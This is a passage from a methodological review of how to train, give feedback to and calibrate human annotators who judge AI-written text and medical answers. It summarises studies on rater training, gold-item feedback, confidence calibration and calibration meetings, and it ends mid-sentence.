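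Training helped surgeons no more than it helped the clinic supervisors. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees who were stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, describes a comparison by Weitz and colleagues of 21 physicians who scored videos of medical students examining patients. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored four videos and then discussed them. Those physicians were stricter than the rest but no more accurate.

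There is little research on rater training. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, found only 14 prospective studies of training for doctors who rate trainees.

Three differences might explain why da Costa and colleagues' students improved and these doctors didn't. The students trained for a whole day, compared with 90 minutes in Weitz and colleagues' workshop. They were beginners with no habits to unlearn, whereas the doctors had probably been forming their own standards for years. And the students learned explicit rules for judging a written report, which is easier to standardise than an impression of how somebody ties a knot. All three explanations would favour training lay annotators, who are mostly beginners and judge written text. But no trial has compared these explanations, and the evidence that the students improved comes from only two people.

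### Training people to judge AI-written text

The largest test of training on AI outputs had modest results. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, exactly what guessing would give. The researchers then recruited new workers and gave each of them one of three short lessons before the same task:

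| Lesson | What workers did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Started straight away | 50% |
| Instructions | Read that repetition and factual errors are useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style can mislead | 52% |
| Examples | Guessed the source of three texts, seeing the answer and an explanation after each | 55% |
| Comparison | Did the same with three pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written | 53% |

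Only the examples produced a significant improvement, and only when the researchers pooled the results for stories, news and recipes. Each group had 390 workers, so the study would probably have detected a large effect.

The examples did change what workers paid attention to. The share of their reasons that concerned the content of the text rose from 25% to 50%, while the share that concerned form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Workers also became more confident. The share of answers they marked "definitely" rose from about 50% to 65%, but their accuracy rose by only five percentage points. Anyone who judges training by how useful annotators found it, or by how confident they feel, could easily mistake these changes for success.

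Short lessons may still work on other tasks. This one may have been close to impossible, because a paragraph or two of fluent text might contain no reliable sign of who wrote it. Clark and colleagues didn't test experts on the same texts, so we don't know how well experts would have done. An annotator looking for a missing warning about bleeding, by contrast, can check the text for it. The result does suggest that worked examples are a better choice than more instructions if a lesson has to be short, as Rädsch and colleagues also found with surgical images.

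No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training lay annotators before they start brings their ratings of AI responses closer to those of experts. Recent work describes training without isolating its effect. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, 82 assessors received the same training materials as 35 experts but didn't have to pass the experts' selection test. The experts were also professional translators, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. "Training" can also mean several different things. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of how language researchers report on their annotators, records screening and training separately, but counts practice rounds, trial tasks, calibration sessions and earlier experience with the software as training.

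Studies of human-written text suggest that the labelling criteria matter a lot. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) gave eight freelancers feedback on practice posts and up to an hour of phone calls before they labelled empathy in replies to people in distress. The freelancers agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.69, which is high for such a subtle subject. The framework asked about three behaviours one at a time, with examples of weak and strong versions of each. For instance, "I understand how you feel" was a weak sign of understanding, and "This must be terrifying" was a strong one. The study had no untrained group, so the framework, the training or the choice of freelancers could explain this agreement. Kumar and colleagues' comparison found lower agreement with experts on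 this framework.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), student linguists spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussion, but their agreement stayed too low for the labels to be useful in training a classifier. The researchers attributed this partly to their guidelines, which didn't specify whether to label implied judgements as well as explicit ones. Practice won't settle a question that the guidelines leave open, so if trained annotators still disagree, it makes sense to check the rubric before adding more training.

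### Making annotators correct their mistakes before they continue

Annotators can click through a tutorial without learning anything from it. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) tried to prevent this with a method they called Gated Instruction. Crowdworkers read sentences from news articles and marked facts about people, such as their nationality or where they lived. Marking a city as someone's home was an error if the sentence said only that they worked there, even though they probably did live there.

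The method had three stages:

1. In the tutorial, workers learned a few definitions at a time and labelled practice sentences that illustrated them. After a mistake they immediately saw the right answer with an explanation, and they couldn't move on until they had corrected every error.
2. Workers then answered five gold questions and saw the right answer to any they missed. Anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave.
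3. During paid work, workers met further gold questions without feedback, at longer and longer intervals. Those who fell below 80% on the last ten had to stop.

Liu and colleagues compared the results with labels that another team had collected for the same sentences using ordinary gold questions and a majority vote of five workers. On a sample of 200, precision (the share of marked facts that were correct) was 0.77 with Gated Instruction and 0.50 without it. Recall (the share of real facts that workers found) was 0.78 with it and 0.70 without it. A program trained partly on the new labels also extracted facts slightly better, with an F1 of 0.47 compared with 0.43.

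We can't separate the effects of training and selection from these figures, because the method includes both, and the two projects also differed in their websites, pay and workers. The five-question test probably contributed little. Somebody who is right 70% of the time has an 84% chance of getting at least three out of five, so the test mainly removes people who aren't trying. The same person would meet the much stricter rule of eight out of ten only 38% of the time. Liu and colleagues credit the tutorial, and argue that without it many poor workers pass later gold questions by accident.

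They also used the mistakes workers made in a trial run to pick gold questions that people tend to get wrong if they haven't understood the rules. A medical programme could do the same. If many annotators in a pilot accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as adequate advice for a feverish baby, the qualifying test should contain an answer with that fault.

Gated Instruction suits criteria with a definite answer, such as whether a dose is above the limit on the attached sheet. It is harder to apply to a 1-to-5 score, where a one-point difference may be reasonable and forcing the annotator to correct it would teach false precision. If the right answer is already on the screen, a correction is also weak evidence of learning, because the annotator can copy it. In a stricter version, each mistake would be followed by a new item with the same kind of fault, and the annotator could continue only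 after catching it without help.

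## Giving feedback while annotators work

Gold items can train annotators as well as test them. If annotators see the reference label after they answer, the item becomes a short lesson during ordinary work, and these lessons can continue throughout the project. The people running the programme have to decide what each feedback message contains, when and how often to send one, and whether the answers affect pay.

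None of the experiments described here gave feedback to lay people rating the quality of AI answers. The closest one asked people to tell AI-written text from human writing. The others involved tasks such as marking test answers, writing product reviews, labelling medical images and guessing whether an AI was right about coloured dots, so their results apply to rating AI answers only by inference.

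### Verdict only, or verdict with a reason

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks about a sore knee, the model recommends ibuprofen at a normal dose, and an annotator marks the answer safe. A message with only the verdict would read, "You marked this answer safe. The expert marked it unsafe." A message with a reason might add, "The user takes warfarin, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. Watch for ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers whenever the user takes a blood thinner, even at a normal dose."

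An annotator who has never heard of this interaction can't tell from the first message what was wrong. They might decide the dose was too high and start failing sound answers that recommend it. The second message supplies the missing fact, and its last sentence also prepares the annotator for a later answer that recommends naproxen.

| Cause of the error | Verdict only | Verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|
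| Missing knowledge | Reveals that there is an error, but not what it is | Supplies the fact, though only for this kind of error |
| Different standard | Can shift the standard over many items, if the annotator works out which fault they share | Names the fault and how heavily to penalise it |
| Carelessness | Often enough, because the annotator can find the error by rereading | Adds little, and a careless annotator may not read it |

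Some evidence suggests that feedback with reasons works. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments in which newly trained raters of test answers got immediate feedback on about a quarter of their items. Some read a written explanation of the correct score, and others saw a structured form listing the answer's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of feedback made raters more accurate than no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. The form is also convenient, because experts can fill one in faster than they can write a paragraph. But no group saw only the correct score, so the experiments don't show how much the reasons added.

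Attali also proposes a way to keep up the supply of feedback. The system automatically picks some responses, which a group of raters scores, with reasons, as part of their normal work. Everyone else then rates the same responses and immediately sees a summary of those scores and reasons. In a medical programme the first group should be experts, because lay annotators could teach the others a mistake that most of them share.

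*Feedback on teachers' text assessment* reports that feedback made teachers more interested in assessing texts but did not make their assessments more accurate.

### Learning to tell AI text from human text

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people can learn from being told only whether they were right. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue human-written Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, in the same style. This gave them 672 pairs of passages of about 100 words each, with one in each pair by the original author and the other by the model.

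Researchers showed each of 254 native Czech speakers 17 random pairs of passages. For each pair, participants chose the passage that was easier to read and the one they thought a person had written, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the right answer after every pair, without an explanation, or only an overall result at the end.

People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who didn't. The margins of error (62.4% to 67.8%, and 52.0% to 58.7%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while without it they didn't reliably change. Still, feedback added only a little on average, fewer than two correct answers out of 17.

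Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening a false belief. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed more readable. With feedback the ratio was 3.4, so people relied on the belief less but didn't abandon it. A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because nothing had prompted them to drop a bad strategy.

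Most participants were students or volunteers from a university pool, with an average age of 24. The experiment took place in one session and didn't test whether the skill lasted or extended to another model's writing.

Rating the quality of answers is harder to teach this way. Milička and colleagues knew who had written each passage, so their feedback was never wrong. A reference label for a medical answer is an expert's judgement, and another expert might disagree. Their participants also had only two possible answers, so those who were told they were wrong knew which answer was right. An annotator who gives a 4 and learns that the expert gave a 2 still doesn't know which fault led the expert to score it lower.

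One model had also written all the AI passages from the same prompt, so a habit that people noticed in one pair could help with the next. Medical errors have much less in common. Learning about warfarin and ibuprofen won't help anyone spot an overdose of paracetamol, so annotators would need far more items to learn medicine from verdicts alone than to learn a writing style.

### Confidence calibration

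Confidence calibration is how well an annotator's stated certainty matches how often they are right. It matters because an annotator who knows when they are unsure can send the item to an expert.

Milička and colleagues' participants were about equally confident on average with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3), but the two groups were confident about different answers. Without feedback, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 13% lower odds of being right, and people who gave the maximum rating of 7 were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were far more accurate, but the link between confidence and accuracy across the whole scale wasn't statistically significant. Feedback therefore stopped confidence from being misleading, but there is weaker evidence that it made confidence a useful guide to accuracy.

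Any programme that gives extra weight to confident labels should first use gold items to check whether confident annotators are right more often. In the group that got no feedback, this weighting could easily have made the combined labels worse.

A 7-point scale can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not whether someone is too sure of themselves, because a 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. A programme can ask for a percentage instead, before it reveals the reference label. It then groups the answers by stated confidence and calculates:

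calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between average confidence and accuracy)

The formula for calibration error ignores whether the annotator was overconfident or underconfident. Suppose an annotator rates 100 gold items as safe or unsafe. They are 90% confident about 60 of them and get 42 right (70%). They are 60% confident about the other 40 and get 24 right (60%). The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 percentage points, all of it from the items they felt sure about. A useful message would be, "When you say you are 90% sure, you are right 70% of the time." If most of those mistakes involve drug interactions, the annotator should send such items to an expert even when the answer looks fine.

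### After each item or in batches

Immediate feedback reaches annotators while they still remember the item, but somebody has to prepare it in advance or write it very quickly. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tried the second option in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012). Workers on Mechanical Turk each wrote six reviews of products they owned. In one group, an expert assessed each review with a checklist and comments while the worker wrote the next one. A second group assessed their own reviews with the same checklist, and a third got no feedback. The expert also rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

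| Group | Average expert rating | Change per review | Workers who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 5.69 | −0.03 | 47% |
| Expert feedback | 6.01 | +0.10 | 61% |
| Self-assessment | 6.35 | +0.25 | 78% |

Self-assessment and expert feedback both produced better reviews than no feedback, but only the self-assessors clearly improved from one review to the next. The difference between the two groups could be chance, since the analysis included only 20 self-assessors and 36 people with expert feedback. More people also dropped out of these groups than out of the group with no feedback. If the weaker writers left when they saw the task would take more effort, the averages would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

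Asking annotators to check a rating against the rubric before submitting it takes little effort and is worth trying. But the scores they give their own work can't replace an expert's. In Dow and colleagues' study, self-assessors gave their own reviews an average of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews 6.1.

Feedback in batches gives experts more time. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of learning to write difficult reading questions. One group completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback after each round based on grades from three experts. Another group had nearly the same programme, but other crowdworkers did the grading after the second and third rounds. A baseline group only wrote questions.

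To measure question difficulty, the researchers compared people's scores with a language model's on questions where all the human answerers agreed. The model trailed people by 13.9 percentage points on questions from the expert-graded group, 9.7 on those from the crowd-graded group and 7.0 on those from the baseline group. With a second model the gaps were 6.7, 1.4 and 2.9, so crowd grading didn't reliably help. This may be because the crowd graders were less consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts. Feedback from poorly calibrated annotators is therefore a doubtful way to calibrate others.

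The experiment can't show how much anyone learned from the feedback, because only the top 80% of workers continued after each round. Of the 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20% reached the final task. Expert grading took about 30 minutes per worker. Grading 100 annotators would therefore take about 50 hours and cost $5,500 to $12,500 at the rates Mercor advertises for doctors.

None of these experiments compared immediate and batched feedback on the same task. Immediate feedback seems better for missed facts, which are easiest to explain while the answer is still on the screen. Batched feedback suits patterns that appear only over many items.

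### How many items should carry feedback

If one item in four is a gold item, the programme pays for four ratings to get three new labels, so each new label costs a third more. At one in 14, it costs about 8% more.

*Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (McNeil, Parks and colleagues, 2023) compared two rates of feedback. After a tutorial of eight images, 291 people used a phone app to outline skin affected by a complication of transplants. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the expert's outline on one image in four or one in 14, then combined each group's outlines by majority vote. With frequent feedback, the typical error in the estimated area was 9% of the skin shown, compared with 11% with infrequent feedback.

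But the researchers found no sign of learning during the task. Among the 37 people who outlined at least 100 affected images without feedback on them, the hundredth outline was no more accurate than the first. The error also fell to 9% when the researchers combined the work of only the five people in the infrequent-feedback group with the best records on the gold items. For this task, using gold items to choose whose work to trust reduced the error as much as using more of them to teach.

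Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, did find improvement. Over eight days, 426 users of the same app gave 99,238 opinions on whether ultrasound clips showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. Users saw the current label right after answering some clips and only a thank-you message after the others, and they couldn't tell in advance which clips would give feedback. On clips with hidden expert labels, the average user's agreement with the experts rose to 80–81% after about 75 clips.

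The average expert agreed with the consensus of the other five at about the same rate, 80.8%. However, 70% of these clips showed no B-lines, so a user who always answered "no B-lines" would have scored 70%. The study had no group without feedback, and 45% of the users reported medical experience. Each point on the learning curve also averaged only the users still taking part, so the curve would have risen if weaker users had left early.

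A majority vote of the better users matched the experts on 87.9% of clips overall but on only 50% of clips with separate B-lines, compared with 63.9% for the average expert. A programme should therefore track improvement separately for each kind of fault. Frequent feedback also makes sense at the start and after any change to the rubric, with less once an annotator's results level off.

### Personal reports of severity and bias

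Some errors are hard to see one item at a time. An annotator who scores most answers half a point too high may dismiss each difference as a matter of opinion. A personal report averages these differences across items, for example: "On 100 gold items, your scores averaged 0.4 points above the experts'. On the 20 answers that didn't say when to get medical help, they averaged 1.6 points above. On the other 80, they averaged 0.1 above."

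This is more useful than telling the annotator to be stricter, which could spoil the 80 scores that were about right. The report also needs enough items. If the differences between an annotator's scores and the experts' have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is 1.96 / √n, or about 0.4 points for 20 items and 0.2 for 80. So the annotator's leniency about missing advice is clear, but the 0.1-point difference on the other answers could easily be chance.

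Evidence on such feedback comes mainly from language testing. In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to get personal feedback once, twice or not at all, and report that it significantly reduced some of the rating biases they studied. In *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (2007), Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues found "considerable individual variation in receptiveness to the training input" among raters of students' English who trained themselves online. A programme should therefore check whether each annotator's bias shrinks after feedback, and talk to those whose bias doesn't.

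Feedback reports don't require a meeting. *Re-training writing raters online* found that both online and face-to-face retraining made examiners more similar in severity, and online training may have worked slightly better. Raters can improve in one way and get worse in another. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, 11 primary school teachers received training that included individual feedback. Afterwards they ranked students' spoken English more consistently but differed more in how harshly they marked, which a report of rank agreement alone would not have shown.

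### Tying pay to gold items

A bonus can give annotators a reason to read carefully, but it can't supply missing medical knowledge. Nangia and colleagues paid one to the people who checked the finished reading questions. Gold items made up 10% of the work, and workers earned an extra $0.50 whenever they got three out of four gold items right. At the basic rate of $0.75 for two questions, the bonus added only about 3% to their pay. Workers whose accuracy on gold items fell below 50% lost access to the task, which happened to seven people. The study had no comparison group without the bonus, so the bonus's effect is unknown.

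Duggan and colleagues paid cash prizes for agreement with the labels, totalling $1,100, and nobody won more than $25. Prizes this small may work in an app that people use partly for fun or practice, but they can't replace wages.

When pay depends on gold items, a wrong reference label costs an annotator money. Only items that experts firmly agree on should therefore affect pay, and annotators need a way to challenge a label. Larger bonuses also give annotators more reason to work out which items are gold and share the answers.

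### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

If a small share of the reference labels are wrong, a large share of the corrections can be false, and that share grows as annotators improve. Suppose 10% of the labels on safe-or-unsafe items are wrong, and the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' errors. An annotator who is right 70% of the time will disagree with a correct label on 27% of items (0.3 × 0.9) and with a wrong label on 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so about one correction in five will be false. For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, both figures are 9%, so half of the corrections will be false.

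Duggan and colleagues' design carried this risk. Once enough of the better users agreed on an unlabelled clip, the app used their majority answer as feedback for everyone else. If those majorities were as unreliable on separate B-lines as they were on the test clips, the app would often have marked users wrong for identifying separate B-lines correctly. Some of the expert labels were also uncertain, because the researchers broke ties among the six experts at random.

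A "dispute this label" button would help a programme find incorrect labels. If several annotators with good records dispute the same item, an expert should review it again. If the label is wrong, the programme should send a correction to everyone who saw it, because deleting the item won't undo what they learned from it.

Annotators may also recognise gold items. An annotator who rates 100 responses a day, with one in four carrying feedback, will use up a teaching set of 200 items in eight working days. After that, items repeat, and a right answer may come from memory. Showing feedback also reveals that the item was gold, so annotators can pass the answer on to colleagues. Teaching items therefore need regular replacement and can't also be used for monitoring. Both kinds should look like current work, because an old model's style or an unusually obvious error can reveal that an item is gold.

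A third problem is that annotators may learn to predict the expert's label without learning to judge the answer. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In the study, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the result. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. Over 50 trials, accuracy still rose from 55–62% to 86–88% in three of the four groups.

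In the fourth group, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. Accuracy in this group rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence instead of trusting the AI more when its confidence was low. Feedback may lead annotators to stop trusting a misleading sign, such as a confident tone, without teaching them what to look for instead.

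Annotators can find similar shortcuts in a gold set. If every answer in it that mentions warfarin is unsafe, they can score perfectly by flagging the word "warfarin". If one doctor wrote all the labels and dislikes long answers, annotators can learn to mark long answers down. Dow and colleagues' workers may have done something similar. The expert who gave the feedback also judged the results, and separate crowd judges found no significant difference between the groups of workers.

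Matched pairs of gold items make shortcuts less useful. One item might recommend ibuprofen to a user on warfarin, while the other, with the same length and tone, warns against it and tells the user to ask a pharmacist about other painkillers. An annotator who flags both has learned to react to the word "warfarin". Using labels from several experts also makes it harder for annotators to succeed by copying one person's tastes.

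## Running calibration sessions

In a calibration session, annotators who have scored the same items separately meet to compare their scores and agree on how to apply the rubric. Annotators can't argue with a feedback message, but in a session they can object and point out where the rubric is unclear, so that the programme's organisers can correct it for everyone.

Many projects hold calibration sessions, but few check whether they work. Of the four 2026 projects described below, only one measured agreement with experts before and after its session, and that project had no control group.

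### The steps in order

1. Each annotator scores the same 20 or so responses alone and notes a reason for each score. The responses come from the teaching set, so they already have reference labels.
2. A moderator compares the scores with the reference labels and ranks the responses by how far the annotators were from the expert score.
3. The group discusses the responses with the largest differences. Annotators explain their scores first, and then an expert explains the reference label.
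4. The moderator writes down a decision for each response discussed and sends it to everyone.
5. Annotators score a second set of new responses alone.
6. The programme applies a rule, fixed in advance, for who starts paid work, who gets more practice and who leaves.

The ranking in step 2 has to use distance from the expert score, because ranking by disagreement among annotators can miss the worst errors. If all eight annotators approve an answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, that answer would rank low on disagreement and might not be discussed.

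Annotators speak first because their reasons help identify the cause of the error. If an annotator makes a good case against the reference label, the moderator should send the item back to the experts, who settle it as they would any other dispute.

A useful decision covers similar responses as well as the one that prompted it. For example, labellers can apply "An answer about a fever in a baby under three months gets a 1 unless it recommends urgent care" to later answers, which they can't do with "This answer gets a 1". If a decision changes the rubric, the programme needs to recheck the earlier labels that the change affects.

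The rule in step 6 should allow for chance. If an annotator matches the reference labels on 70% of 40 new responses, that score has a margin of error of 14 points, so the second round can identify people who are far below the standard but can't rank the rest. Individual follow-up helps with borderline annotators. *Thinking about making the right mark*, a study of examiner training, describes how a senior examiner reviews some of each examiner's marking soon after the meeting and sends written feedback, with a phone call or email if necessary.

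### A workshop on AI counselling replies

Only Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured a change. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, they studied whether mental-health support chatbots do too much of people's thinking and coping for them. Three clinical experts wrote a rubric with 20 attributes, five for the user's message and 15 for each reply, such as how directive the reply is and whether it asks an open question.

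Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored replies from five AI models. They then attended a workshop about their disagreements and scored a different set of replies. The three experts scored both sets and agreed on a standard. The table gives the share of each reviewer's ratings that matched that standard.

| Reviewer | Before workshop | After workshop | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
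| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (excluded) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The researchers kept the first six reviewers, whose average agreement rose by 4.6 points to 78.8%. With R7 included, the average rose by 3.8 points, from 73.6% to 77.4%. Excluding R7 therefore raised the final average by 1.4 points without any improvement in the reviewers' labelling.

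The decision about who continues should wait until after the second round. R6 had the lowest score before the workshop but then improved as much as anyone. Dropping the weakest reviewer after the first round would have removed R6 and kept R7.

Onboarding and workshops took 15 hours and cost $1,500, or about $214 for each of the seven reviewers. Writing the manual and calibrating the experts took 40 hours and cost $2,500. The main round of scoring took 163 hours and cost $6,528.

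Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the workshop. Reviewers also had more practice by the second round, and the second set may have been easier. Half of the reviewers could have started with one set and half with the other to rule this out. Bad luck in the first round probably contributed too, because reviewers with low first scores generally gained the most.

The sets were also small. Each reviewer gave up to 400 ratings per round, but these covered only five user messages and 25 replies, at 80 ratings per message. Even if all 400 ratings were independent, the margin of error on one reviewer's change would be about 6 points, and only the changes for R5 and R6 clearly exceeded that.

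The paper's published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its breakdown of the second round by type of attribute implies average agreement of about 77.0% for the six reviewers. If the first-round figures are right, the gain would be 2.8 points instead of 4.6. In both calculations, neighbouring scores count as a match on six of the 20 attributes. Exact agreement in the second round was about 70%.

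Finally, these reviewers had clinical training, and several had worked with people at risk of suicide. The workshop mainly had to get them to apply a rubric in the same way to ideas they already knew. Lay annotators might gain more from a workshop because they have more to learn, or less because a short workshop can't replace clinical training.

### Three other protocols from 2026

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had people rate recordings of a customer-service voice agent at Salesforce. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) rated feedback that teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model had written on programming students' answers. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) rated whether AI advice gave people practical help or only comfort.

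| Study | Raters | Calibration | Measured change in agreement with experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | Seven clinical trainees | Two scoring rounds with a workshop between them | Yes, without a control group |
| Sayyad and colleagues | Three contractors new to the product | Five shared recordings, then one moderated meeting | No |
| Chen, Haldar and colleagues | Three of the researchers | Three rounds of 20 items, with a meeting after each | No |
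| Ariel and Laban | The two researchers | Ten shared responses, then discussion of scores two or more points apart | No |

The voice-agent raters still differed widely after their meeting. Their average scores for the clarity of the agent's speech ranged from 3.74 to 4.85 out of 5. On sound quality during interruptions, all three scores were within a point of each other for only 17.7% of recordings. Chance-corrected agreement was close to zero on all eight qualities. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to scores bunching near the top of the scale. That explanation fits the handling of accents, where the average score was 4.88, but not interruptions, where it was 3.20.

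The meeting may have been too limited to help much. The group changed none of the rubric's descriptions and recorded its interpretations only informally. The researchers concluded that two of the eight criteria needed rewriting because people interpreted them differently. Written decisions might have exposed these differences before the three raters scored 209 recordings.

The student-feedback team refined its rubric after each round. Across all 360 pieces of feedback, including the 60 used for calibration, pairs of raters gave the same score about 79% of the time, and their kappa for the total score was 0.55 to 0.58. The o1 model used the final rubric but didn't go through the calibration rounds, and its kappa with the raters was 0.31 to 0.41. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the model differs from a person in other ways and favoured its own feedback.

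Ariel and Laban report the most encouraging result for lay annotators. Two outside raters, recruited through the research platform Prolific, scored 191 responses, and their average scores agreed with the researchers' at a weighted kappa of 0.82 to 0.90. The rubric may explain much of this agreement, because raters imagine the reply without its purely supportive sentences and judge whether a complete answer remains, which takes no medical or legal training. The researchers also defined the standard themselves, so the result doesn't show that lay raters can detect wrong advice.

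### Agreement can rise without accuracy

A calibration session can make annotators more consistent but less accurate. Suppose an answer tells the parents of a feverish two-month-old to ring a doctor "if it doesn't improve", and the expert score is 1. Three annotators give it 2, 3 and 5. The annotator who gave it 5 argues confidently that the answer is clear and kind and mentions a doctor, and the group settles on 4.

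| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Average distance from expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 |
| After discussion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

The annotators went from no agreement before the discussion to full agreement afterwards, but the discussion led the most accurate annotator to accept a dangerous answer. If a programme tracked only agreement, the session would look like a success.

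Convergence can also reduce the value of a majority vote. Suppose three annotators are each right about 70% of safe-or-unsafe items, and their errors are unrelated. Any two of them agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of items. The majority is right more often than any one of them:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If a session leads all three labellers to judge exactly as one of them did before, they will always agree. Each will still be right 70% of the time, but because they now make the same mistakes, the accuracy of their majority label will fall by 8 points, to 70%.

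Annotators may develop a shared standard that differs from the experts', so the expert score needs to be part of the discussion, and the second round should measure agreement with experts as well as among annotators. In Badawi and colleagues' second round, the six reviewers matched one another 75.6% of the time and the experts 78.8%, so they don't seem to have developed a separate standard.

### When crowdworkers argue over answers

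Discussion can improve accuracy even without an expert present, at least when the written rules determine the answer. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether a sentence showed that somebody had lived in a particular place. The rules are not obvious; for example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city.

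Workers first passed a training course and a test. After they answered difficult questions alone, the system paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a text chat. Either person could end the chat without changing their answer. A comparison group instead saw one written argument for the opposite answer and could then reconsider.

Discussion raised accuracy on these questions by 16.7 percentage points, and the written argument raised it by 6.8. In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles with many possible answers, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had chosen puzzles with one clearly best answer, and workers earned more if they ended a discussion with that answer.

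These gains are for questions the workers had just discussed, whereas a calibration session is meant to improve later work. Workers also answered four new questions alone, about where people lived. Their accuracy was 73.9% after discussion, 69.3% after written arguments and 66.7% with neither. Differences this small could easily be chance. In the transcripts, about 79% of changed answers came from a persuasive argument and only 18% from learning something about the task's rules, which may partly explain the weak effect.

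There is therefore better evidence that discussion corrects difficult labels than that it trains annotators. Discussion is also slow. Each discussion about where someone lived took a worker 225 seconds on average, including waiting, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider after reading an argument. Chen, Bragg and colleagues suggest keeping discussion for the hardest work, such as building test sets, because for ordinary training data the money may be better spent on extra labels.

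Their workers could also cite a rule that settled the question. The researchers had given each rule a short name after noticing in pilots that arguments based on the guidelines were more persuasive. Workers used the names in 70% of discussions, although this didn't make a correct outcome more likely. Annotators discussing warfarin and ibuprofen can cite a fact that settles the question only if the interaction is on their fact sheet or one of them already knows about it. Otherwise they may agree on the wrong answer.

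### Whether examiners need to meet

Exam boards in England have long held meetings to standardise examiners before marking starts. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, tested these meetings in a controlled experiment with examiners marking history papers for the GCSE, an exam taken at 16. One group attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. A second group met and decided by consensus, and a third had no meeting. The three groups' reliability afterwards didn't differ significantly.

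The examiners nevertheless valued the meetings. In a survey reported in *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002), 35 of them rated the meetings' usefulness at 6.25 out of 7 on average, the same as the mark scheme. One respondent felt more consistent and more confident afterwards.

These examiners already knew the subject and had marked a similar paper, so they may have had little left to learn. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009) randomly assigned 12 new and 12 experienced psychology examiners to training with or without a meeting. Everyone read an explanation of the mark scheme, marked practice answers and discussed some of their marking with a team leader by phone. For one set of practice answers, half the examiners went through their marks at a meeting, while the others opened an envelope containing the team leader's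 marks and reasons.

On nearly all questions, both groups moved closer to the team leader's marks. The improvement also carried over to similar questions that the training hadn't covered. The meeting itself added very little:

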